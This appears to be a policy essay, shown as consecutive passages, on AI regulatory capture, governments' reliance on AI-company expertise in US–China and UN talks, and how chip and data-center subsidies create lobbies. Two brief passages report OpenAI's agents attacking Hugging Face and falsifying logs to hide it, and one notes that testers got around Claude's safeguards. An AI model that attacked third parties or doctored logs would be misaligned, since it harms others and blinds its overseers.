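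A better test may come in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the proposed FRONTIER Act to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. If the signatories defeat those requirements by arguing that the accord already provides for audits, the evidence of capture will be much stronger. If they support the bill, the accord will look more like a first step toward regulation.

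### Do safety rules protect the leading labs?

The opposite accusation is that leading AI companies want safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest firms, which are best organized to influence those laws. He would rather have judges apply general law, such as liability for harm, to AI.

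Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. The large company might gain overall from the audit if the small one left the market.

A law can avoid this by applying only to models trained with computing power above a threshold, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms too. If the price of computing power fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million in four years. Better algorithms also weaken any such threshold, so it could become both too strict for small firms and too loose for safety. Ball prefers regulating frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models.

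There is little evidence that leading labs seek safety rules to hold back competitors. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet commercialized their products successfully, which is a much weaker reason now. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $5 million audit would add half a percent to that cost. This is a good argument for firms that compete at the frontier, but not for a small developer covered by a badly drawn rule.

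A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. The economist W. Kip Viscusi made a similar claim about textile firms, which stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust standard once they had complied with it. He presumed that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any rule could also explain why the standard lasted.

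Some companies that complain of regulatory capture would themselves benefit from fewer rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such companies and give the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Its founders later funded Leading the Future. These companies could still be right about their rivals. The specific policies a lab lobbies for would be more informative than its general support for regulation. A lab that wanted to shut out competitors would oppose exemptions for small developers and favor rules with high fixed costs.

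None of these accusations yet passes the whole test. The H200 decision comes closest, because policy clearly moved toward Nvidia after heavy lobbying, but nobody has shown that Trump would have decided differently without it. The Megaspeed allegations would be more serious if proven. The accord has not displaced any known law, and the United States has no federal licensing rule for frontier models that could keep small developers out. Much of the missing evidence is in private records and conversations. House committees planned to interview Huang and Teter in early December, and in January Democrats will gain the power to subpoena documents from Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

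## Governments' dependence on AI companies' expertise in international talks

An AI company can influence a government without donations, job offers or pressure if officials have nobody else to ask. The company may not intend this influence, in which case it falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Such influence is likely in international talks, because negotiators must judge whether another country could secretly break a promise about AI, and most people who know how to train frontier models work for AI companies.

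Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are discussing a cap on training. A company could shape the American position in four steps:

1. The company holds the models, the test results and the records of how its data centers run.
2. Officials need this information to judge how dangerous the models are and whether inspectors could detect a secret training run.
3. The company chooses what to share. Its engineers don't have to lie, but they know most about the problems they have worked on, and a company has little commercial reason to study how outsiders could inspect it.
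4. Negotiators drop the options they can't show to be workable, and bargain over the rest.

In a hypothetical case, officials think there is a 50 percent chance that inspectors could verify the cap. If verification is impossible, the company's engineers will always say so. If it is possible, they will still call it impossible 60 percent of the time, because inspections would burden their employer. When the engineers say it is impossible, officials who allow for this bias should still see a 37.5 percent chance that it would work, while officials who trust the engineers completely would see none. Either group might drop the idea, even though an independent test might have shown that verification was possible. Negotiators also bargain at home, in what the political scientist Robert Putnam called a two-level game, so the same engineers may advise the legislators who have to approve a deal.

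Companies also influence how much is known about their products' risks. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) point out in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* that a firm can look for harms early, but only with resources it could have spent on innovation, and that regulators typically assess products only once they are on the market. If no company pays to study a risk, officials can't learn about it by asking companies. In the paper's model, regulators should in some cases do all of the investigating themselves.

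### Why asking more companies may not help

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that officials can end up knowing less if they ask several companies instead of one. In their model, a regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, already profits from an existing product, while the others, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves. Each firm develops its own version of the technology, and the best version takes the whole market. The firms know how good every version is, but the regulator has only their recommendations.

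An entrant with the best version of a technology will recommend approval even if that version is harmful, because otherwise it earns nothing. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its advice. The incumbent is more believable, since it recommends approval only if its new product would earn more than its old one. But it keeps quiet about good technologies that would let a rival take its market.

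When there is only one firm, the regulator learns all she needs. As the number of firms grows, the best version is more likely to belong to an entrant, whose advice is of no use to her. The table applies the model to a case where each new version has a 50% chance of beating the existing product.

| Firms | Some new version beats the existing product | A regulator who bans by default approves | A regulator who allows by default stops a harmful technology |
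|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is closest to American policy, because developers in the United States don't need a federal license to release a frontier model. A regulator who allows by default changes her mind only if no firm asks for approval, which becomes less likely as more firms enter.

The result depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn a lot from existing models, so they have more to lose from a bad decision than an entrant does. The regulator could also spot a firm that lied if three or more firms told the truth. Callander and Li set this possibility aside because a firm that gains nothing either way has no reason to lobby. That may be too pessimistic for AI, where rivals and employees sometimes dispute a company's claims in public.

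The model also excludes hard evidence, such as a test result that the regulator can check herself. It therefore supports letting officials run their own tests more than it supports ignoring what companies tell them.

### Where governments get their knowledge

Governments learn about frontier AI through several arrangements, and companies can refuse to take part in most of them.

| Source of knowledge | Can companies refuse? | Who can publish? |
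|---|---|---|
| British and American AI institutes | Yes | The institutes, within terms the companies accepted |
| Drafting of the EU code of practice | Yes | The European Commission |
| Information powers in the EU's AI Act | No | The Commission, except for trade secrets |
| AI summits | Yes | Governments and companies, each for themselves |
| UN Security Council briefing | Yes | The speakers, in public |
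| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Whoever the company's agreement allows |

Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023. Congress gave the American institute only about $10 million in 2024. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that major private labs spend more than Britain's £100 million in a week. This comparison exaggerates the institutes' disadvantage, because testing a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Skilled people are harder to get, but the British institute had hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

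The bigger weakness is that AI safety institutes depend on companies for access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release, though no law required them to. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could decline to renew such an agreement, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

The institutes have nevertheless published results that were awkward for AI companies. In November 2024 the British and American institutes reported that their testers could routinely get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic still gave them access to later models. In September 2025 the American institute published a harsh evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without the company's permission because anyone can download them. That evaluation shows that officials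 can study an open model independently, but it is poor evidence that they would be as harsh about an American company, since criticizing a Chinese rival suited their government.

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing requests with legal powers. In July 2025 it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, drafted under the lead of independent experts. About 1,000 people and organizations took part, and developers had separate workshops with the drafters, so companies supplied some of the expertise behind rules meant for them. Signing was voluntary, and most major developers signed, but Meta refused. Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it isn't binding.

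The AI Act itself is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Chatham House's complaint that regulators rely on voluntary access no longer holds for Europe, at least in law. The power to run tests may prove more useful than the power to demand documents, because a company can't hand over the results of a test that nobody ran. Testing will take staff and money. According to Chatham House, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the whole act, which covers much more than frontier models.

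An older case suggests that a regulator with a strong law behind it can build its own expertise. In 1970 Congress ordered drastic cuts in car emissions, but let the new Environmental Protection Agency suspend the standards for a year if automakers couldn't meet them. A legal settlement forbade the automakers from sharing their research on emissions controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency responded with its own technical assessments and a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975. The law probably helped by making strict standards the default, which gave companies seeking a delay a reason to present evidence.

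At AI summits, officials meet executives but get little information they can check. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, for example, sixteen companies issued their own safety commitments alongside the governments' declaration.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei had proposed for the whole industry. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators on site could see failed tests and internal disagreements that a company would leave out of its reports. They would reduce governments' dependence on AI companies only if they could report to officials without the company's approval and stay even if the company later wanted them to leave.

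### The Security Council briefing

On September 23, 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The other speakers included Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed two academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford, as the expert speakers for the Council's AI debate a year earlier.

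The Council had already heard an AI company warn governments against depending on companies. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told members that big technology companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*).

*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in 2026 Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents. Delangue, by contrast, concluded from his team's experience that the world needs more open AI, and that concentrated control is a bigger risk than powerful models. His team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents,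 but the models' safeguards interfered, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

Callander and Li's reasoning implies that a company is most believable when it recommends something that would cost it money. Strict international rules might cost OpenAI and Anthropic money, but Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that the two executives want. Delangue had an interest too, since his company's business is hosting open models. Diplomats without their own experts could see that the speakers disagreed but would have had trouble judging who was right.

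### Do countries' positions follow the companies?

The American position on AI did not change when the companies' advice did, which suggests that the government does not simply take its view from them. The day before the briefing, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. After Altman and Amodei had spoken, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, without a global regulator.

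The government with the best access to OpenAI and Anthropic rejected their main request. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which officials adopt whatever the leading experts tell them. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not share Altman and Amodei's position. Officials who already want light regulation can find a company that recommends it, so expertise doesn't explain which company they believe.

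Britain's institute relies on companies' goodwill, which might make the British government defer to them. But Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House reports that the government promised to regulate AI at home but then concentrated on attracting American investment. If so, the prospect of investment probably did more to hold back regulation than a lack of information did.

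Economic interests explain much of the European record too. At the briefing, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework, but France and Germany had earlier lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models on which other products are built, citing competitiveness. A government can want its own companies to succeed without being misled by them, but if it asks those companies how much a rule would cost, dependence on their expertise would also push policy toward weaker requirements.

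In China, AI companies may depend on the government instead, because the state directs the leading labs. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. In July, China had launched an AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. But Chatham House doubts that China could accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential models and training. China's public statements don't reveal whether that objection would come from companies guarding their secrets or from the state guarding its military plans.

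Rivalry explains the American and Chinese positions more simply than dependence does. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would stay ahead. Someone with that aim would resist a cap even if they knew exactly how to verify it. Companies may still influence the rivalry indirectly, because the size and value of the lead are technical questions, and officials get some of their answers from the labs.

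### What followed the US–China dialogue

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21, two days before the Security Council briefing, that China and the United States had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal resembled Amodei's request for incident reporting, but the talks were already under way when he spoke. Companies could have suggested the idea to officials privately beforehand, though there is no public evidence that they did.

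After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models before the leaders' next meeting in November. Such an exchange would draw on AI companies' expertise, since they do much of that testing.

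The November meeting in Shenzhen produced a narrower result. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that Trump repeated on the day of the meeting that he would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI. The agreed principle applied to the two countries' armed forces and put no limit on training or releasing frontier models.

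Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was leading talks on cooperation while his department helped restrict China's computing power. The rule is hard to attribute to companies' advice, since it shrank the market for American chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

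Dependence on companies will probably matter more when officials work out how the incident channel will operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without these rules, American officials could warn China only about incidents that companies chose to disclose or that outsiders detected. If companies disclosed half of all serious incidents and outsiders detected a fifth of the rest, officials would learn of 60 percent. A reporting law that raised disclosure to 90 percent would raise that to 92 percent.

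Even a company that wants to report every incident may miss some, because AI agents can falsify logs, as OpenAI's agents did to hide their attack on Hugging Face. The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Officials without technical staff would probably ask the companies where to set the threshold, and each company would have a reason to suggest one that excludes its own accidents.

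## How government support for AI builds support for itself

Governments rely on AI companies for advice, and they also support the industry's growth with tax credits, land and contracts. People who benefit from this support may then campaign to keep it. Both of Pierson's kinds of feedback can lead them to do so. Resource effects come from the money, organization and incentives that a policy provides. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from the policy about a problem, their interests and what is normal.

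How a government distributes aid affects which groups organize. In the 1930s, Sweden and the United States both supported farm incomes. Sweden propped up prices without limiting production, which appealed to small farmers and helped strengthen their alliance with urban workers. The American programs mobilized richer farmers, whose main lobby often joined conservatives in Congress to oppose urban liberals' proposals. Aid to chipmakers, data center owners and university researchers could likewise create lobbies with different aims.

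Interpretive effects can favor a policy or count against it. Hugh Heclo, who studied the British and Swedish welfare states, found that once officials had adopted social insurance for one risk, they tended to see it as the natural response to others. But reformers in both countries also started out wanting to replace the old poor law. Such learning is hard to prove, because a politician who cites a past success to justify an AI subsidy may be using it only as an argument.

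### Why a subsidy can be easier to keep than to get

Coate and Morris (1995) argue in *Policy Persistence* that subsidies last because firms adapt to them and then have more to lose if they end. They call the common explanation, that recipients form a lobby, seriously incomplete. A group strong enough to keep a subsidy should have been strong enough to get it in the first place, so the explanation has to show what the subsidy itself changed.

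Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm earns 10 a year with a subsidy and 8 without it. It would spend up to 2 on lobbying for the subsidy. If lawmakers will accept the public cost only when the firm spends at least 5 on lobbying, they won't adopt the subsidy. Now suppose they adopt it anyway for a year, perhaps during a crisis, and the firm specializes in the subsidized product. It then earns 12 with the subsidy but only 3 without it, so it would spend up to 9 on lobbying to keep it. That is enough to get lawmakers to renew a subsidy that the firm's lobbying could not have won a year earlier.

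The firm has reason to specialize even if it expects to pay 5 for the renewal. Over two years, specializing brings 12 + 12 − 5 = 19, while staying flexible and letting the subsidy lapse brings 10 + 8 = 18. But if the firm believed lawmakers would end the subsidy whatever it offered, specializing would bring only 12 + 3 = 15. The firm would then stay flexible and would not fight hard when the subsidy ended. An expiry date therefore prevents entrenchment only if firms believe lawmakers will enforce it.

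In Coate and Morris's own model, adapting also lowers the price a lawmaker charges for the subsidy. Suppose a firm can earn 10 in an unsubsidized business or 14 in a subsidized one, and moving between them costs 3. (These numbers are also invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.) Before the firm moves, the subsidy is worth 14 − 3 − 10 = 1 to it. After the firm moves, losing the subsidy would force it to pay to move back, so keeping the subsidy is worth 14 − (10 − 3) = 7. The difference, 6, is twice the moving cost.

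If the subsidy costs the public 12, society's net loss is 11 when the firm has to move to collect it, but only 5 when the firm is already there. A lawmaker who will accept 2 units of social loss for each unit of campaign money would want 5.5 from a firm that has yet to move and 2.5 from one that already has. The firm can offer 4.5 less than the lawmaker requires before it moves and 4.5 more than required afterward.

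In the model, lawmakers have a reason to refuse even a useful temporary subsidy. If the subsidy brought the public a one-time benefit of 20, one year would be worth its cost of 12, but a second year would raise the total cost to 24, more than the benefit.

Coate and Morris point out that their result depends on several assumptions. If moving were free, the subsidy would not persist. The model also assumes that only the firm lobbies. If the public organized too, subsidies whose costs exceed their benefits would not pass. Finally, it assumes that voters cannot elect a less pliable lawmaker. AI subsidies may fit the last two assumptions poorly, since opponents of the industry have organized and won elections. Researchers could test the model's prediction that subsidies should last longer where recipients have sunk more money into investments that depend on them.

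### The campaign for the chip tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave chipmakers $39 billion in grants and loans and a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in American plants. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025, so a company that builds a $10 billion plant now gets a $3.5 billion credit. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to end, calculates from official estimates that the credit will cost more than $70 billion, nearly three times the original forecast.

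A few companies receive most of the money. Nineteen companies have reported specific amounts in their financial filings, totaling $14.7 billion, and Intel accounts for two-thirds of that. The total leaves out Samsung and SK hynix, which do not file with the American securities regulator, and TSMC and Micron, which do not report the credit separately.

Plants qualify only if construction begins by the end of 2026, and the industry has campaigned for more time. In May 2025 the American chipmakers' association, SIA (2025), backed a bill to raise the credit to 35 percent and extend it for four years. Congress granted the higher rate but did not extend the deadline. A year later SEMI (2026), a global association of chip companies and their suppliers, and 23 of its members asked for a multi-year extension. Those members included Intel, TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, according to 서's *미 민주당 의회 장악…삼성·SK하이닉스,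 반도체 35% 세액공제 연장 주목*. Samsung and SK reported spending $2.62 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, though this covered other issues too.

Legislators responded in August, when the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee and its senior Democrat endorsed an extension of the credit. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend it for five years. The Korean outlet iNews24 points out that their states have major Samsung and TSMC plants.

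The credit may not have created the constituency that defends it. TSMC announced its Arizona plant two years before the CHIPS Act passed. Samsung and Texas Instruments announced new plants in Texas in 2021, and Intel broke ground in Arizona that year. Cato cites an analysis which found that 65 percent of the CHIPS Act grant money that could be matched to projects went to projects announced before the law passed. If these companies would have built anyway, they did not adapt to the subsidy in Coate and Morris's sense. Congress instead gave an already strong industry a benefit to defend.

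The US-Taiwan Business Council's *USTBC Signs Letter to Congress on AMIC Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026), however, reproduces a letter in which 18 trade associations claim that the credit "catalyzed" over $640 billion of investment. They concede in a footnote that some of those investments are not eligible for it. Neither figure shows how much difference the credit made. A company that had already announced one plant might still have added a second because of the credit.

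Ending the credit would also take nothing from plants already under way, unlike ending the yearly subsidy in the example. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that a company can meet the deadline by starting significant physical work or by spending 5 percent of the cost. For a $10 billion plant, spending $500 million by December would protect a credit of $3.5 billion if work continues. Treasury rules then allow up to ten years for the plant to open.

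The deadline therefore encourages companies to commit money quickly, but those that meet it have less reason to fight for an extension. Companies planning more plants at sites they have already developed probably have the most at stake. Micron, for example, plans four plants in central New York, and the credit for the first two alone is estimated at about $16 billion.

Some of the campaigners have never received the credit, so they are not defending an existing benefit. The credit excludes chip design and the production of materials, and SEMI supported a bill in November 2025 to include suppliers. Either these companies learned from the credit that Congress might pay them too, or they would have asked for help even without it.

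By late November 2026, support from both parties and most of the industry had led to a larger subsidy, but the extension had not passed. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) suggests that Congress could attach the extension to a government funding bill due by December 11, though Democrats might wait until they control both chambers in January.

### Stakes, exemptions, land, computing and contracts

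Other forms of government support differ in how much recipients would lose if they ended. The table compares them.

| Instrument | Who receives what | What recipients lose if it ends | Defense so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tax credit | Chipmakers get 35 percent of a plant's cost | Help with plants not yet begun | Strong |
| Federal equity stakes | Intel and Wolfspeed have the government as part owner | Little, since the money is already theirs | Little sign of it |
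| State tax exemptions | Data center owners pay no sales tax on equipment | A saving at each replacement of servers | Strong, with some defeats |
| Federal land and fast permits | Developers get sites and quicker approval | Help with later projects | Little sign of it |
| Public computing | Researchers get computing time | Access to machines, though their skills carry over | Moderate, mainly from universities |
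| Defense contracts | AI companies get paid work | Income from one customer | Mixed |

An equity stake may change the government's interests more than the company's. In August 2025 the federal government took about 10 percent of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. If a limit on AI reduced Intel's market value by $20 billion, the government would lose about $2 billion on paper. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but anyone can follow a share price, and voters could easily connect a loss to the officials who bought the shares.

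State tax exemptions fit Coate and Morris's model better than the chip credit does, because owners benefit again whenever they replace their equipment. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, a data center owner who replaces $1 billion of servers every six years saves $60 million each time. The owner can't move the building to another state if the exemption ends. In 2023, Virginia increased companies' stake in its exemption by offering to continue it until 2040 for those that invest at least $35 billion there, and until 2050 for those that invest $100 billion.

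But the model leaves out the bargaining power a state gains because the building can't be moved. A developer can threaten to build elsewhere before construction, but once the data center is built, legislators can withdraw the exemption with less fear that it will leave. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has lobbied to keep these exemptions, yet some states have begun to pause or repeal them.

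Federal land and permits are weaker cases. Once a developer has its permit, it doesn't need the permitting program again until its next project. In January 2025, Joe Biden ordered agencies to support large data centers and clean energy plants, partly on federal land. Six months later, Trump replaced that order with his own, which also offered federal land and sped up permits but dropped Biden's clean energy conditions. Developers had no time to build on those sites in between, so adaptation to Biden's policy can't explain why Trump kept offering this help. A belief in both parties that the country needs data centers is a more likely reason.

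Publicly funded computing for researchers could create a constituency that wants alternatives to the leading companies. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot program that gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Universities have supported a bill to make the program permanent. Kilic (2025) argues in *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* that public investment in AI research can reduce dependence on big technology companies. Academics would defend such a program for the sake of their own work but could still favor a cap on the much larger models that only companies can afford to train.

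Defense contracts pay the frontier developers directly. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such a contract gives a company access to officials and a reason to keep them happy, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's commercial sales, and a company that had built its products mainly for the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

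### When recipients outgrow their support

Firms can also adapt so that a subsidy matters less to them. After the Second World War, Japan protected its carmakers with high tariffs and strict controls on foreign investment. Kilic describes how the companies used this period to improve their technology and invest in research. Once they could compete abroad, protection at home mattered less to them, and Japan abolished its tariff on imported cars in 1978. American negotiators kept complaining about other barriers, so some protection may have remained.

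To extend the earlier example, a firm that learns enough might earn 15 with a subsidy and 14 without it. It would then pay only 1 to keep the subsidy, less than before it adapted. Coate and Morris's result requires firms to become more dependent on support, but a successful industrial policy may make them less dependent.

Companies can keep asking for government money after they succeed. South Korea's government guided the country's industrialization and then shifted its focus to research and technological infrastructure. South Korean companies became world leaders in semiconductors, and two of them now lobby the American Congress for a tax credit. A company that could survive without a subsidy may still find it worth spending a few million dollars on lobbying to get one.

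### What officials and voters learn from AI policy

Pierson drew on the political scientist Douglas Arnold to explain that voters respond to a policy only if they notice an effect and can trace it to a government decision and the people who made it. Tax credits often meet neither condition, because Congress doesn't have to vote on them each year. A chipmaker can see exactly what the CHIPS credit is worth, but no one receives a bill for its official cost of about $200 per American.

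Supporters and opponents of the credit agree that few people are paying attention to it. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wrote in November that hardly anyone was talking about the credit's expiry, according to iNews24, and Cato described it as a subsidy "no one is talking about". Data centers are part of the same AI expansion as the chips, but voters are much more likely to notice and react to them because their neighbors can see them and talk to one another.

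Senator Ron Wyden, the Finance Committee's senior Democrat, supports extending the chip credit but has proposed new taxes on data centers and wants to deny them several tax breaks that other businesses get. Cato considers this inconsistent, since the subsidized plants make the chips that fill data centers. TSMC's Arizona plant, for example, produces wafers for Nvidia's AI processors. Wyden could reply that chips also go into cars and medical devices. His position suggests that support for one part of the AI supply chain does not automatically spread to the rest.

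Recipients often present their subsidies as part of a national race. When SIA backed the higher credit in 2025, its president talked about what the United States must do "to win the chip race". The 18 trade associations wrote about first-mover advantages and ensuring that other countries build on American technology. Gelsinger warned that China, with heavy state support, had gone from making almost no flat-panel displays in 2004 to holding 72 percent of the world market for liquid-crystal displays in 2024. These statements show how companies argue for money, but not whether officials learned the argument from earlier subsidies. Officials may have believed it before the companies used it.

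There is even less evidence about voters. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, so most did not think that competition ruled out regulation. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Neither poll isolates the effect of presenting AI as a race. Researchers could test this by describing the same subsidy to some people as aid to industry and to others as a way to beat China, then asking both groups about the subsidy and about a cap on AI training.

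Turning a technology into a national showpiece carries a risk for its supporters. Pierson gives the example of NASA, which chose a crewed shuttle over unmanned alternatives. Its supporters hoped the attention drawn by crewed flights would strengthen support for the space program. When the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the same attention badly damaged NASA's reputation. A government that promotes AI as a source of national strength could likewise find it harder to escape blame for a serious accident.

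### Supporting chip plants and opposing limits on AI

A company can defend its subsidy without opposing limits on frontier AI. The 18 trade associations did not mention such limits in their letter. They represent makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices as well as technology companies, and many of these businesses could do without larger AI models.

How much a chipmaker would care about a training cap depends on what it sells. Suppose a $10 billion plant will earn $15 billion over its life, and a new subsidy would add $3.5 billion. If 30 percent of its income comes from AI chips, and a third of those are for training frontier models, a cap could cost it at most $1.5 billion. It would have more than twice as much reason to fight for the subsidy as to fight against the cap. A plant that sold only AI memory, with the same share going to training, could lose $5 billion and would care more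 about the cap. (The numbers are again invented.)

The same organizations can still campaign both for subsidies and against regulation. A trade group that campaigns for a subsidy gains practice and contacts that it can later use to oppose regulation. TechNet, one of the associations that signed the letter, is weak evidence of this effect because it opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, before it signed the letter, and its members include AI developers with their own reasons to resist regulation.

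Nvidia is further evidence that companies can oppose limits without this subsidy. It designs chips and has other companies manufacture them, so the credit mostly goes to its suppliers. Yet in 2025, to protect its sales in China, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a measure giving American buyers priority for AI chips from the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on this campaign.

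A year later Nvidia was losing that fight. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the next defense bill that would tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. One target was ASML, a Dutch equipment maker that expected about 20 percent of its revenue that year to come from China. ASML had signed SEMI's letter supporting the credit, but belonging to the coalition behind a popular subsidy did not protect it. The government's 25 percent share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China did not stop the bills either, although that share would have been about $600 million on the sales Nvidia reported for the three months to October. Competition with China, which companies cite when they ask for subsidies, had also led members of both parties to support restricting what those companies could sell.

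## Users, workers and shareholders as possible defenders of the industry

Chipmakers can lobby Congress, but they have few votes. The best-documented cases of policy feedback involve millions of people who received a government benefit and then became more politically active. If the people who use AI, work for the industry or own its shares began defending it in the same way, a limit on frontier AI would be much harder to pass.

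### How pensions mobilized older Americans

Older Americans were once the least politically active age group, but by the early 1980s they were the most active. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* explains that Social Security gave retirees money and free time, a visible stake in what government does, and a common identity that parties and the AARP could appeal to. When the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees in 1981, older people sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposal soon failed.

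Much else changed over those decades, so the timing is weak evidence. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, used a better test. Richer people usually participate more in politics. But the poorest two-fifths of retirees got over 80 percent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got only 18 percent. If dependence on the program drives political activity, poorer retirees should be more active than richer ones when Social Security is the issue.

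Poorer retirees were more likely than richer ones to have written to an official to complain about Social Security payments. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind rose with income up to a point, then fell. In a separate 1981 survey, 81 percent of older people followed news of Social Security closely, compared with 54 percent of younger adults.

The evidence on participation comes from only 235 older people, few of whom had written a letter. Some of those letters may have been about a missing payment rather than about saving the program.

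### What veterans did with the GI Bill

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans' education and training, and 51 percent of those who served in the Second World War used these benefits. Mettler found in *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy* that veterans who used them reported belonging to 50 percent more civic associations than other veterans and were more active in politics. Education gave them skills, and many felt they owed something in return.

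Veterans who chose to study may already have been more inclined to join civic groups. IVMF's *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement* (2016) adds that Mettler surveyed veterans in 1998, when nearly two-thirds had died and the rest had to recall events from decades earlier. Claremont Review of Books' *No Soldier Left Behind* objects that she doesn't compare veterans with non-veterans. This omission weakens her claims about the postwar period more than her comparison among veterans.

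These veterans became active citizens, but they had little reason to form a lobby for a benefit they had finished using. Beneficiaries' political activity can even hurt the politicians who backed a program. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that old-age assistance mobilized elderly Republicans, which cost Franklin Roosevelt votes in Republican-leaning counties.

### When a benefit creates a constituency

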